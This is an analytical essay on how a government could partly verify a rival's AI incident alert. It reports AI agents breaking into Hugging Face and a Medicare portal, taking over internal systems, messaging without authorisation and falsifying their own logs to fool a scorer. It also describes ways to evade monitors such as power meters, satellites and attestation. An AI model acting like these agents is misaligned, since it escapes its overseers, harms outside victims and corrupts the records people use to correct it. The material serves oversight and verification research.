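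By METR's account, OpenAI was forthcoming, but the first selection of evidence was too small. The reviewers began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a larger, overlapping set of 1,196. The reviewers then learned that a word they had taken for a stage of the agents' project was the name of an agent. With only the first set, they could have published mistakes even though nobody had lied to them.

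METR also knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting reviewers. It acknowledged that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. A government has even more control than a company over what foreign inspectors see, and it can refuse to invite them again.

The inquiry was also narrower than the kind METR has called for. According to The Decoder, METR's proposed full investigation would try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and test whether the developer's remedies address the cause. METR thinks this could take weeks or months, and that a shorter inquiry could provide the basic facts first. A recipient of an alert who is deciding whether to pause for a month would probably have to rely on those basic facts.

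### Logs that the agents had altered

The agents' attempts to fool the scorer made the evidence less reliable. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained false records of what an agent had done. All the falsified entries the reviewers found were small, obvious experiments. Their automated search missed some cases, including one by the agent that started the main message board, so the true number is probably higher. The reviewers also could not rule out subtler falsification.

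Most transcripts were also missing a little of the agents' activity. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator control of the system that stored it. The agents could in principle have altered the messages before OpenAI copied them, though METR thought this unlikely.

The reviewers partly got around these problems by comparing records. They picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that sent each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the board's activity. The transcripts also matched Hugging Face's report that it cut off the intruders on 13 July. To hide a large part of the attack, an agent would have had to alter two sets of OpenAI's records consistently, and Hugging Face would still have had its copy.

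The transcripts were too long for the three reviewers to read, so they relied on AI agents to search them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made errors, and METR found that they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR noticed no deliberate lies but was not confident it would have caught one. A recipient should therefore avoid analysing a rival's logs with a model the rival built.

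### The portal that nobody was watching

The Australian incident began on 18 June, American time, when an internal OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which uses emails and text messages that the government later released, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. The team found it while reviewing billions of old test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the website, 84 days after the breach and at least 29 days after learning of it.

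The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened it about 36 hours later, began testing the claim after the weekend, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The agency could check the report this quickly because OpenAI had described what the agent did and which part of the site it used.

The confirmation showed that the portal had the weakness OpenAI described, but not that an AI agent had used it in June or that the agent had acted on its own. A person who had broken into the portal deliberately could have sent the same email. The government depended on OpenAI to know what the agent's task was and that nobody had ordered the intrusion.

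Some details were still unsettled when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in late September. Services Australia believed the agent had written files to an internal server, but Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* says this was still under investigation. OpenAI's email had mentioned one small test file. The company said its review found no evidence of access to patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese said the evidence so far showed no broader compromise, and that the investigation would also look at why government systems had missed the intrusion.

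Australia had a victim with access to its own servers but no independent knowledge that anything had happened. Hugging Face detected its own intrusion because it was looking for attacks and the agents took thousands of actions there. A short visit to a little-watched website is much easier to overlook. Many of the incidents reported through a US–China channel could be similarly hard to notice, and the recipient would then first hear of them from its rival.

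The Australian government was responsible for the delay after the email. The agency did not contact OpenAI for more details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that relays the Guardian's reporting. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman earlier that month and said Altman did not mention the breach.

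On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, together with six reports. They did not include the Australian breach, although OpenAI had known about it for more than a month. The framework puts cases that affect an outside organisation on a "Slow Track". A reader who treated the six reports as a full list would have wrongly concluded that nothing had happened in Australia. Similarly, a lack of alerts from a state does not show that it has had no incidents.

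### When the company's word is most of the evidence

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some dating back to April. Anadolu Agency (July 2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that a malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems. The public learned of the earliest breach from the developer, at least three months after it happened. Once the victims knew, they could look for traces in their own records, but they could not have reconstructed the faulty test setup that Anthropic blamed.

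Google took a similar time. In September it confirmed incidents that had occurred in May during tests of its Gemini models. By then, a victim could have deleted the relevant logs, which many organisations keep for only a limited period.

In an earlier case, in November 2025, Anthropic accused a Chinese state group of using Claude to run a spying campaign in which AI did most of the work. The entry *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach*, from a wiki on AI-enabled attacks, gives the number of targets as about 30. Anthropic said it had detected the campaign in mid-September, about two months before its report. Beijing denied the accusation.

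Security researchers objected that Anthropic had given too little technical evidence. Defenders normally want the addresses, files and other traces that intruders leave, so they can search their own systems for them. Anthropic also did not name the targets, so outsiders did not know whose records to ask for. The company may have wanted to protect the victims or its detection methods, but a sceptic in Beijing could dismiss the report without explaining away any particular piece of evidence.

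Publishing those traces would have let outsiders check only part of the claim. Other organisations might have confirmed that somebody attacked them, and perhaps that the attacks came from the same source. To confirm that Claude did most of the work, outsiders would have needed Anthropic's records of its users' sessions. To confirm that the users worked for the Chinese state, they would have needed further evidence that the company did not publish in full.

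Outsiders sometimes get better evidence, as in the Mexican case. According to the same wiki entry, the security company Gambit Security recovered the attacker's files and disclosed the campaign in February 2026. A single operator had used two AI platforms against nine government targets for about seven weeks. Gambit did not have to rely on a developer's account of what the AI had done, but only because the attacker had left the files where someone else could find them.

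### The four claims compared

The Hugging Face and Medicare cases are detailed enough to compare with the four claims in an alert.

| Claim in an alert | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Something happened | The victim established this itself and published it 3 days after the attack ended | The agency noticed nothing for 84 days, then confirmed the flaw 5 days after OpenAI's email |
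| The cause | OpenAI identified its agents after 7 days; reviewers corrected the motive after 44 days, using OpenAI's records | Known mainly from OpenAI's account |
| The hazard is shared | The software maker listed eight flaws; METR notes that agents from other companies have also set up message boards | OpenAI described a flaw in one agency's site; nobody outside has shown how many other sites or models pose the same danger |
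| The requested action is right | Users could easily replace their credentials, as Hugging Face advised | The agency could test the flaw and repair it |

Victims' records were most useful for confirming that an incident had happened. They did not show why the agents acted as they did. Finding out whether others faced the same hazard took two kinds of evidence. JFrog could confirm that other users of its software were exposed, but somebody would have to test other companies' models to learn whether they would behave the same way.

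Confirming the incident alone changes the recipient's decision less than it might expect. In the earlier example, the recipient was 90% sure of the incident and put the combined chance of a shared hazard at 31.5%. If a victim's records make the incident certain, the combined chance rises to only 35%. That is just above the 33% needed for a pause, but well below the 50% needed if the rival keeps working during the pause. Confirming the cause as well would raise it to 50%. If the recipient instead found the same weakness in its own models, the combined chance would be 63%, even with the cause still in doubt.

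Outsiders also had little way to check whether OpenAI had taken the precautions it reported. OpenAI said that by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the main model behind the attack. METR's reviewers could not use the model themselves and had only OpenAI's statement that its own researchers could not use it either.

### If the developer were in a rival state

If a Chinese company's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Beijing had reported an accident but refused to admit investigators, Hugging Face would still have its record of the attack, the agent's logs from the outside computing service, and a server name pointing to the company. JFrog could still examine the flaws in its own software. Outside investigators could date the attack, list what the agents took, and show that software had carried it out at great speed.

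Outsiders would not have the agents' reasoning, the test instructions, the messages on the company's internal server or the alerts its staff had missed. Without these they would probably settle on the wrong motive, as Hugging Face did. They would also find it hard to rule out a state-ordered operation. Cautious behavior by the agent would not rule one out, since a careful spy would also be cautious. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

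Beijing could supply some of the missing evidence without giving outsiders access to the laboratory. It could show that it held the credentials the intruder had stolen, which would tie the attack to the company's agents, much as the same kind of evidence did for OpenAI. This would not show who, if anyone, had ordered the attack. To argue that nobody had, Beijing would need to release logs, and Washington could doubt them because either the agents or the government could have altered them. Records held outside China would reveal changes to the logs of what the agents did at Hugging Face, but not to the logs of their instructions and reasoning, which exist in only one place.

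A failure that stayed inside a company would be even harder to confirm. OpenAI's agents had been passing each other unauthorised messages since May, and in July some of them took over part of the company's internal infrastructure. Outsiders learned of this from OpenAI's public account of the Hugging Face attack.

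## Ways to check part of an alert without access to the reporter's systems

Partial verification means confirming some of an alert's claims without access to the reporter's systems. In an alert, the reporter claims that something happened, gives a cause, warns that others face the same hazard, and asks for a response. Some methods of checking these claims need nothing from the reporter beyond the alert, while others need the reporter to hand over evidence in a form that protects its secrets.

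Most research on checking AI claims across borders concerns treaties that would limit AI development. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concluded that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed would need years of research before they could be used. But an alert is mostly about one event, so some methods that are too weak for a treaty can still help check it.

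### Records that victims and network operators hold

If an agent attacked computers outside the laboratory, the people who run those computers can help confirm it. The alert should give the times of the attack, the network addresses it came from, and details of any files the agent left behind. The recipient passes these to victims, internet providers and hosting companies, which search their own records for matches.

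Cloud companies may know more about an incident than its victims do. They already record which chips a customer rents, for how long, and how much power and network traffic the customer uses, because they need this for billing and fraud detection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which reviews 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware, rates these records as usable today. The records don't cover computers that an AI company owns, where many serious failures would begin.

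A deceiver could carry out a real attack and call it an accident, or plant false traces, as the Olympic attackers did. It could also name only the victims whose records fit its story, so the recipient should also check with some organisations the alert doesn't mention. If the alert lists five attacked servers and a hosting company finds twelve, the reporter either doesn't understand the incident or is hiding part of it.

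The reporter gives away little about its model. A search can take hours if the records still exist. The recipient should be careful about sending its findings back, because they could show the reporter which of the recipient's networks are weak.

### Testing the recipient's own models

The recipient can test whether its own models share a hazard by trying to reproduce the failure. The reporter sends the instructions that triggered it, the conditions, and how often it happened. The recipient's engineers then run the same instructions on their own models, in an isolated environment in case the reporter's files are harmful.

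Engineers trying to reproduce the reported fault need enough attempts for a negative result to be informative. If the fault appears in one run out of ten, the chance of seeing 30 clean runs in a row is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If it appears in one run out of 100, they need more than 300 clean runs to be as sure. Doing that many runs is easy when each is a short exchange with a chatbot, but not when each is an agent task that lasts for days.

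Some failures might not appear in such a test. Hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and a single agent might have done nothing alarming.

A reporter could cheat by sending instructions that make almost any model misbehave and presenting the result as a rare fault. Engineers who receive the alert can catch this by trying the instructions on older models that people have used for years without trouble. If those models also misbehave, the weakness is probably ordinary.

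Any competent AI developer could run these tests today, but the reporter has to hand over a working example of the failure. The recipient can keep the results to itself. A successful test shows that the recipient has a problem of its own, which matters more for its decision than whether the reported incident happened, something the test can't show.

### Satellites and other outside observation

Satellite images can show that a data centre exists, roughly how large it is and sometimes how busy it is, but not what went wrong inside a model. They therefore mainly help the recipient check what the reporter says about its own precautions, such as closing a site.

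*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre satellites can find. Large data centres need cooling equipment that looks out of place on buildings of their size. In the study they rely on, a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but missed all four smaller ones in the sample. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a government were hiding its data centres, nobody could rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 such chips.

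Thermal cameras can show activity as well as buildings. SatVu (2025), which sells thermal images taken from space, published a 3.5-metre-resolution image of a bitcoin-mining data centre in Texas that shows details of its cooling systems and substations. Images can also expose misleading statements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found inconsistencies between companies' announcements and what was happening on the ground.

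Air pollution is another clue. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) used two-week averages of readings from a NASA satellite instrument to track emissions from the gas power plant that supplies SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis. The plant's emissions first became detectable in December 2025, at about 530 kilograms an hour. After February 2026 they averaged about 870 kilograms an hour, some 19 times the level implied by the plant's permit.

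The method would not have detected the plant if the plant had stayed at that level. A data centre that runs on the ordinary power grid has no plume of its own, and a one-week pause could disappear in a two-week average. The instrument covers the United States but not China, although satellites in lower orbits could support similar work elsewhere.

A deceiver could close a site where nothing important was running and move the real work to a smaller one. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) describes another option, which is to hide the work underwater. Heat from deep, widely spaced units disperses before it reaches the surface, and SatVu's newer satellite can't measure absolute sea temperature. These checks require nothing from the reporter, but they don't show what caused an incident or whether others face the same hazard.

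### Hash commitments

A reporter that isn't ready to share its logs can still commit to their contents on the first day, so that it can't rewrite them later to match what the recipient finds.

A hash function is a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, called the file's hash. Anyone who applies the formula to the same file gets the same hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 64 characters. The hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with d7a8fbb3. With a full stop added, it begins with ef537f25. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash, or to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

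A hash commitment has four steps:

1. The reporter puts its records in a file and adds a long random number.
2. It computes the hash of the file and sends only the hash with the alert. The recipient records the date.
3. Later, the reporter "opens" the commitment by handing over the file, including the random number.
4. The recipient computes the hash for itself. If it matches, this is the same file that the reporter had on the day of the alert.

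The random number prevents guessing. Without it, a file containing only one of 5,000 company names and one of 365 dates would have about 1.8 million possible versions, and a laptop could hash them all in seconds to find the match.

The reporter can also reveal part of a log and keep the rest secret. It hashes each entry with its own random number, hashes the results in pairs, and keeps pairing and hashing until one hash is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree. The reporter first sends only the final hash. To prove later that an entry was in a log of about a million (2²⁰) entries, it sends the entry, its random number and 20 hashes from the tree. The recipient can use these to recompute the final hash.

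*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that committing to the full trace of a computation by Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, took only 5.8 milliseconds.

A matching hash proves that a record has not changed since the reporter committed to it, but not that the record was true. The hash will still match if an official invented the log before hashing it, or if an agent had already falsified it, as some of OpenAI's agents did with their transcripts. A dishonest reporter could also send hashes of several different logs and later reveal whichever one fits best, so the recipient should accept only one hash for each named set of records. If the reporter never reveals the record, the hash provides no evidence.

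A commitment is useful because the reporter has to make it before knowing what the recipient will find. Suppose a victim's records show five break-ins over four days, and the victim has shared the times only with the recipient. A reporter that had invented its log would have to guess the hour of each break-in from 96 possibilities, so its chance of getting all five right would be one in 96⁵, or about one in eight billion. The test fails if the reporter saw the victim's records before committing, because it could copy the times, or if it ordered the attack, because it would already know them.

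### Signed logs and hardware attestation

A hash sent with the alert protects the log only from that moment on, which might have been too late for the message board that OpenAI's agents controlled. A company can protect its logs earlier by including in each new entry the hash of the previous one, so that changing an old entry changes every later hash. If the company also deposits the latest hash with an outsider every hour, nobody can secretly rewrite anything older than an hour. A digital signature, made with the company's secret key, lets others confirm who deposited the hash.

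Software for this exists and is easy to use in advance, but it is useless if a company installs it after the incident. It can't prevent somebody from entering false information or keeping a second set of logs.

Hardware attestation makes it harder for the company's staff to falsify the record. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret key into it. When the chip starts, it hashes the software it loads and signs the hashes with the key. The recipient can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key and learn whether the chip was running, say, an unmodified logging program.

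Nvidia's H100 already has this feature, but Ansari notes that the versions then available didn't support jobs spread over several chips, and training a leading model takes hundreds or thousands. Researchers have also repeatedly broken Intel's SGX, an older system for running protected programs. Ansari thinks more research and development is needed before attestation can withstand a government that has physical control of the chips. The aim should be to make tampering detectable, as nuclear inspectors try to do, rather than impossible.

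Beijing would also have to trust keys issued by an American company, and Washington would have the same problem with Chinese chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for methods built into chips. They expect states to be able to get around both these methods and external monitoring devices until research progresses substantially.

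*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic at the connection between a data centre's computers and the outside world. If OpenAI had installed such a device, it should have captured the agents' traffic to Hugging Face, whatever the agents did to the logs inside. The device is so far only a schematic design.

The reporter could protect its secrets by disclosing only the log entries about the incident, but the recipient would then have to worry about what the withheld entries contain.

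### Zero-knowledge proofs

A reporter might claim that its newest model gives accurate instructions for making a pathogen. The reporter won't give the model to its rival, and the rival has no reason to trust a transcript. The reporter can instead use a zero-knowledge proof, which doesn't reveal the model's weights. It commits to the weights, runs the model on an agreed input, and produces a short proof that the output came from those weights.

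*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how the prover rewrites the model's calculations as arithmetic, much of which reduces to very long sums. The other side then uses a procedure called sumcheck to check these sums without adding up all the terms.

For example, suppose the prover has committed to the numbers 3, 1, 4 and 2 and claims that they add up to 10. The formula 3 + x − 2y gives these four numbers when x and y are each 0 or 1.

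1. The prover adds the formula up over both values of y and sends the result, 4 + 2x. The recipient puts in x = 0 and x = 1, gets 4 and 6, and confirms that they add up to 10.
2. The recipient picks a random value for x, say 5, where 4 + 2x is 14. The prover puts x = 5 into the original formula and sends 8 − 2y. The recipient puts in y = 0 and y = 1, gets 8 and 6, and confirms that they add up to 14.
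3. The recipient picks a random value for y, say 7, where 8 − 2y is −6. The prover opens its commitment at x = 5 and y = 7, and the recipient confirms that the original formula gives −6 there.

If the prover had claimed a total of 11, it would have had to send a false formula in the first step, such as 4 + 3x, which matches the true one only at x = 0. At x = 5 the false formula gives 19 instead of 14, so the prover would have to keep sending false formulas until the last step exposed it. A sum with a billion terms takes only about 30 rounds. Real systems choose random values from an enormous range, so a false claim is very unlikely to pass by chance. They also disguise the prover's answers so that the answers reveal nothing about the hidden numbers.

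Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but making one is slow. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one run of a model with 13 billion parameters on an input of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) takes nearly 15 minutes. Proving a single step of lightweight fine-tuning takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself, so proving the whole training of a leading model is out of reach. They also list a company's claim of far faster proofs for a 31-billion-parameter model, made in a blog post that has not been peer reviewed.

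*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for auditors. The auditor says what it will measure, and the model's owner commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test questions. The owner then proves the model's score on them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the parts of the computation that the prototype covers took 131 seconds to prove and less than half a second to check.

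This order stops an owner from training a model to do well on questions it has already seen. But a reporter that sends a false alert wants its model to do badly. It could train a model to give dangerous answers, commit to that model, and then correctly prove that the model gives them. The proof would not show that any company meant to use the model or that the fault was an accident. The recipient would also need evidence that the weights were the company's real ones, such as a hash the company deposited before the incident.

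Even a perfect proof would require the reporter to give up some secrecy, because in this design the auditor has to know the model's architecture. For now, the method is most useful for showing how a small model responds to a few inputs.

### An evaluator both sides accept

Outside evaluators could examine evidence that neither government would show to the other. Before any incident, the two governments would agree on who the evaluators are, which questions they may answer and what they may publish. After an alert, the evaluators would visit the reporter's site or work in what Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted data centre, where both sides are confident their secrets won't leak. They would read the logs, run the model and give the recipient short answers to questions such as whether anyone ordered the agent to attack.

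This is the only method here that could test all four claims. METR and Redwood did something similar at OpenAI's invitation, though their findings came out more than a month after the attack. The US and Chinese governments have not announced an evaluator that both would accept.

A deceiver could hide logs or give the team a different model from the one that failed. Scher and Thiergart suggest using protected hardware to confirm that it is the same model, but they doubt that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced state. Ansari cites an auditing framework by Brundage and colleagues whose highest level includes short-notice inspections and taking sample chips apart to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues say this level is not yet feasible.

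Evaluators could also interview staff. Baker and colleagues think interviews and whistleblower programmes need relatively little preparation, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about the deception and how loyal those people are. If each person independently has a 2% chance of revealing the secret, a lie involving ten people has an 18% chance of being exposed, and one involving 50 has a 64% chance. A government can lower these chances by threatening its employees.

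### Whether the reporter itself pauses or patches

If the reporter pauses along with the recipient, it loses 10 in the earlier example and no longer gets ahead. A liar would be unlikely to accept that, so the reporter's pause is evidence that the alert is honest.

Installing a patch is much weaker evidence because it costs only 1, so a liar might do it to look sincere. But it is easier to confirm. Many servers show which version of a program they run, so the recipient can scan the reporter's public networks to see how many servers have been updated.

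A pause in training is harder to confirm because the data centre can keep serving customers. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes detecting training with a power meter that the operator doesn't control, such as one clamped around the site's input cable. In a large training run, the chips alternate about once a second between computing, which uses a lot of power, and exchanging results, which uses less. Serving customers doesn't produce this regular pattern.

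In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator didn't try to hide them, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Only one of the eight hiding techniques tested worked. Drastically varying the amount of work in each step hid up to 73% of the five-minute readings, but over a full day the meter still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale tests, this technique also required 93% to 267% more computing to train a model to the same standard.

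Suppose the recipient thinks there is a 40% chance that the reporter is secretly training a model at the site. If a power meter there detects no training for a day, that chance falls to about 8%, even if the operator uses the best trick to hide it. But Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power data, and other equipment whose power use has a similar rhythm could set off the detector. The reporter would also have to allow a meter at each site, which would reveal when it was training.

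*The Closing Window* (2026) describes a last resort for cases where neither side trusts such monitoring, in which a state switches off or disconnects its AI chips and lets the rival's inspectors confirm that it has done so. A state that was lying would be even less willing to do this, because it would also lose the income from the chips' ordinary use.

A pause can still mislead the recipient if the reporter had planned a break between projects anyway, or if it continues the work at a hidden site. Patell and Guest point out that a government's aims can also change after it sends a signal. A pause that has lasted a month is therefore better evidence than an announcement of one, and the recipient should keep checking.

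### Combining the checks

A recipient can combine several results by using odds instead of percentages. Suppose it starts with a 10% chance that the hazard is real, based on its own evidence. That is one chance for and nine against, or odds of 1 to 9. It then runs two checks:

- A hosting company's records match the alert. The recipient would expect this in 60% of cases if the hazard were real and in 20% if it were not, so the result favours a real hazard by 3 to 1.
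- Its engineers find the fault in their own models, using tests they wrote themselves. The recipient would expect this in 80% of cases if the hazard were real and in 20% if it were not, so the result favours a real hazard by 4 to 1.

Multiplying the odds by 3 and then by 4 gives 12 to 9, or a probability of 12/21, about 57%. This is above both the 33% needed for a pause and the 50% needed if the rival keeps working. If the engineers had not found the fault, the recipient would have divided by 4 instead of multiplying by 4, and the probability would have fallen to about 8%.

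Multiplying is valid only if the checks are independent, meaning that if one is misleading, the other is no more likely to be. If both relied on the same hosting company's records, multiplying would count the same evidence twice. Counting only the stronger check gives odds of 4 to 9, or a probability of 31%, which is just too low for a pause.

Now suppose that both checks use material from the reporter, such as its server logs and a demonstration it prepared. The recipient thinks that if there were no hazard, there is a 30% chance the reporter would have doctored this material, and doctored material would pass as often as real evidence does.

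If the hazard is real, both checks come out positive in 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of cases. If it is not, both come out positive in 4% of cases with honest material and 48% with doctored material, or 17.2% overall. Two positive results are now only about 2.8 times as likely when the hazard is real as when it is not. The odds of a real hazard become 2.8 to 9, a 24% chance.

| Source of the evidence | Chance that a reporter with no hazard doctors its material | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the hazard is real |
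|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent outside sources | – | 12 | 57% |
| Hosting company's records and the reporter's demonstration | 30% | 6.3 | 41% |
| Both from the reporter | 15% | 4.5 | 33% |
| Both from the reporter | 30% | 2.8 | 24% |
| Both from the reporter | 100% | 1 | 10% |

More checks on the same material would hardly help. With a 30% chance of doctoring, even an unlimited number of successful checks could multiply the odds of a real hazard by at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, which would raise its probability to 27%. Replacing one of the reporter's items with an outside record raises it to 41%.

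A hash commitment can make the reporter's own material more useful by lowering the chance that it was doctored. If the reporter had to commit to its logs before learning what the victims' records showed, and the opened logs matched those records, the recipient might lower that 30% to 15%. The same two checks would then be just enough to justify a pause.

The recipient should ask for a hash in its first reply, since the reporter can send one in minutes and a hash sent weeks later is much less useful. While it waits for the logs, the recipient can contact victims and test its own models. The slower methods require the two governments to have made arrangements before an incident.

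| Option | Claims it tests | Speed | What the reporter exposes | Available today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims' and operators' records | Something happened; sometimes where the attack came from | Hours to days, if the records survive | Traces of the attack, little about the model | Yes |
| Recipient tests its own models | The hazard is shared; whether a repair works | Hours to weeks | A working example of the failure | Yes |
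| Satellites and emissions data | Whether the reporter has closed a large site | Days to weeks | Nothing | Yes, mainly for sites above 10 megawatts |
| Hash commitment | None by itself; stops later changes to evidence about the event and its cause | Minutes to send; the check waits until the reporter opens it | Nothing at first, then whatever it opens | Yes |
| Signed, linked logs | The cause | Hours, if in place beforehand | The entries it opens | Yes |
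| Hardware attestation | Which software produced the evidence | Minutes, if in place beforehand | The software's identity | Partly; not secure enough against a state |
| Zero-knowledge proof | How a particular model behaves | Minutes for a short run of a small model | The model's architecture | Prototypes |
| Evaluator both sides accept | All four | Weeks | A lot to the evaluator, less to the recipient | For companies, but not between these two governments |
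| Reporter patches | Weak evidence that it believes its own alert | Hours to days | Little | Yes |
| Reporter pauses | Strong evidence that it believes its own alert | At least a day with a power meter | When its sites are training models | Meter tested only in simulation |
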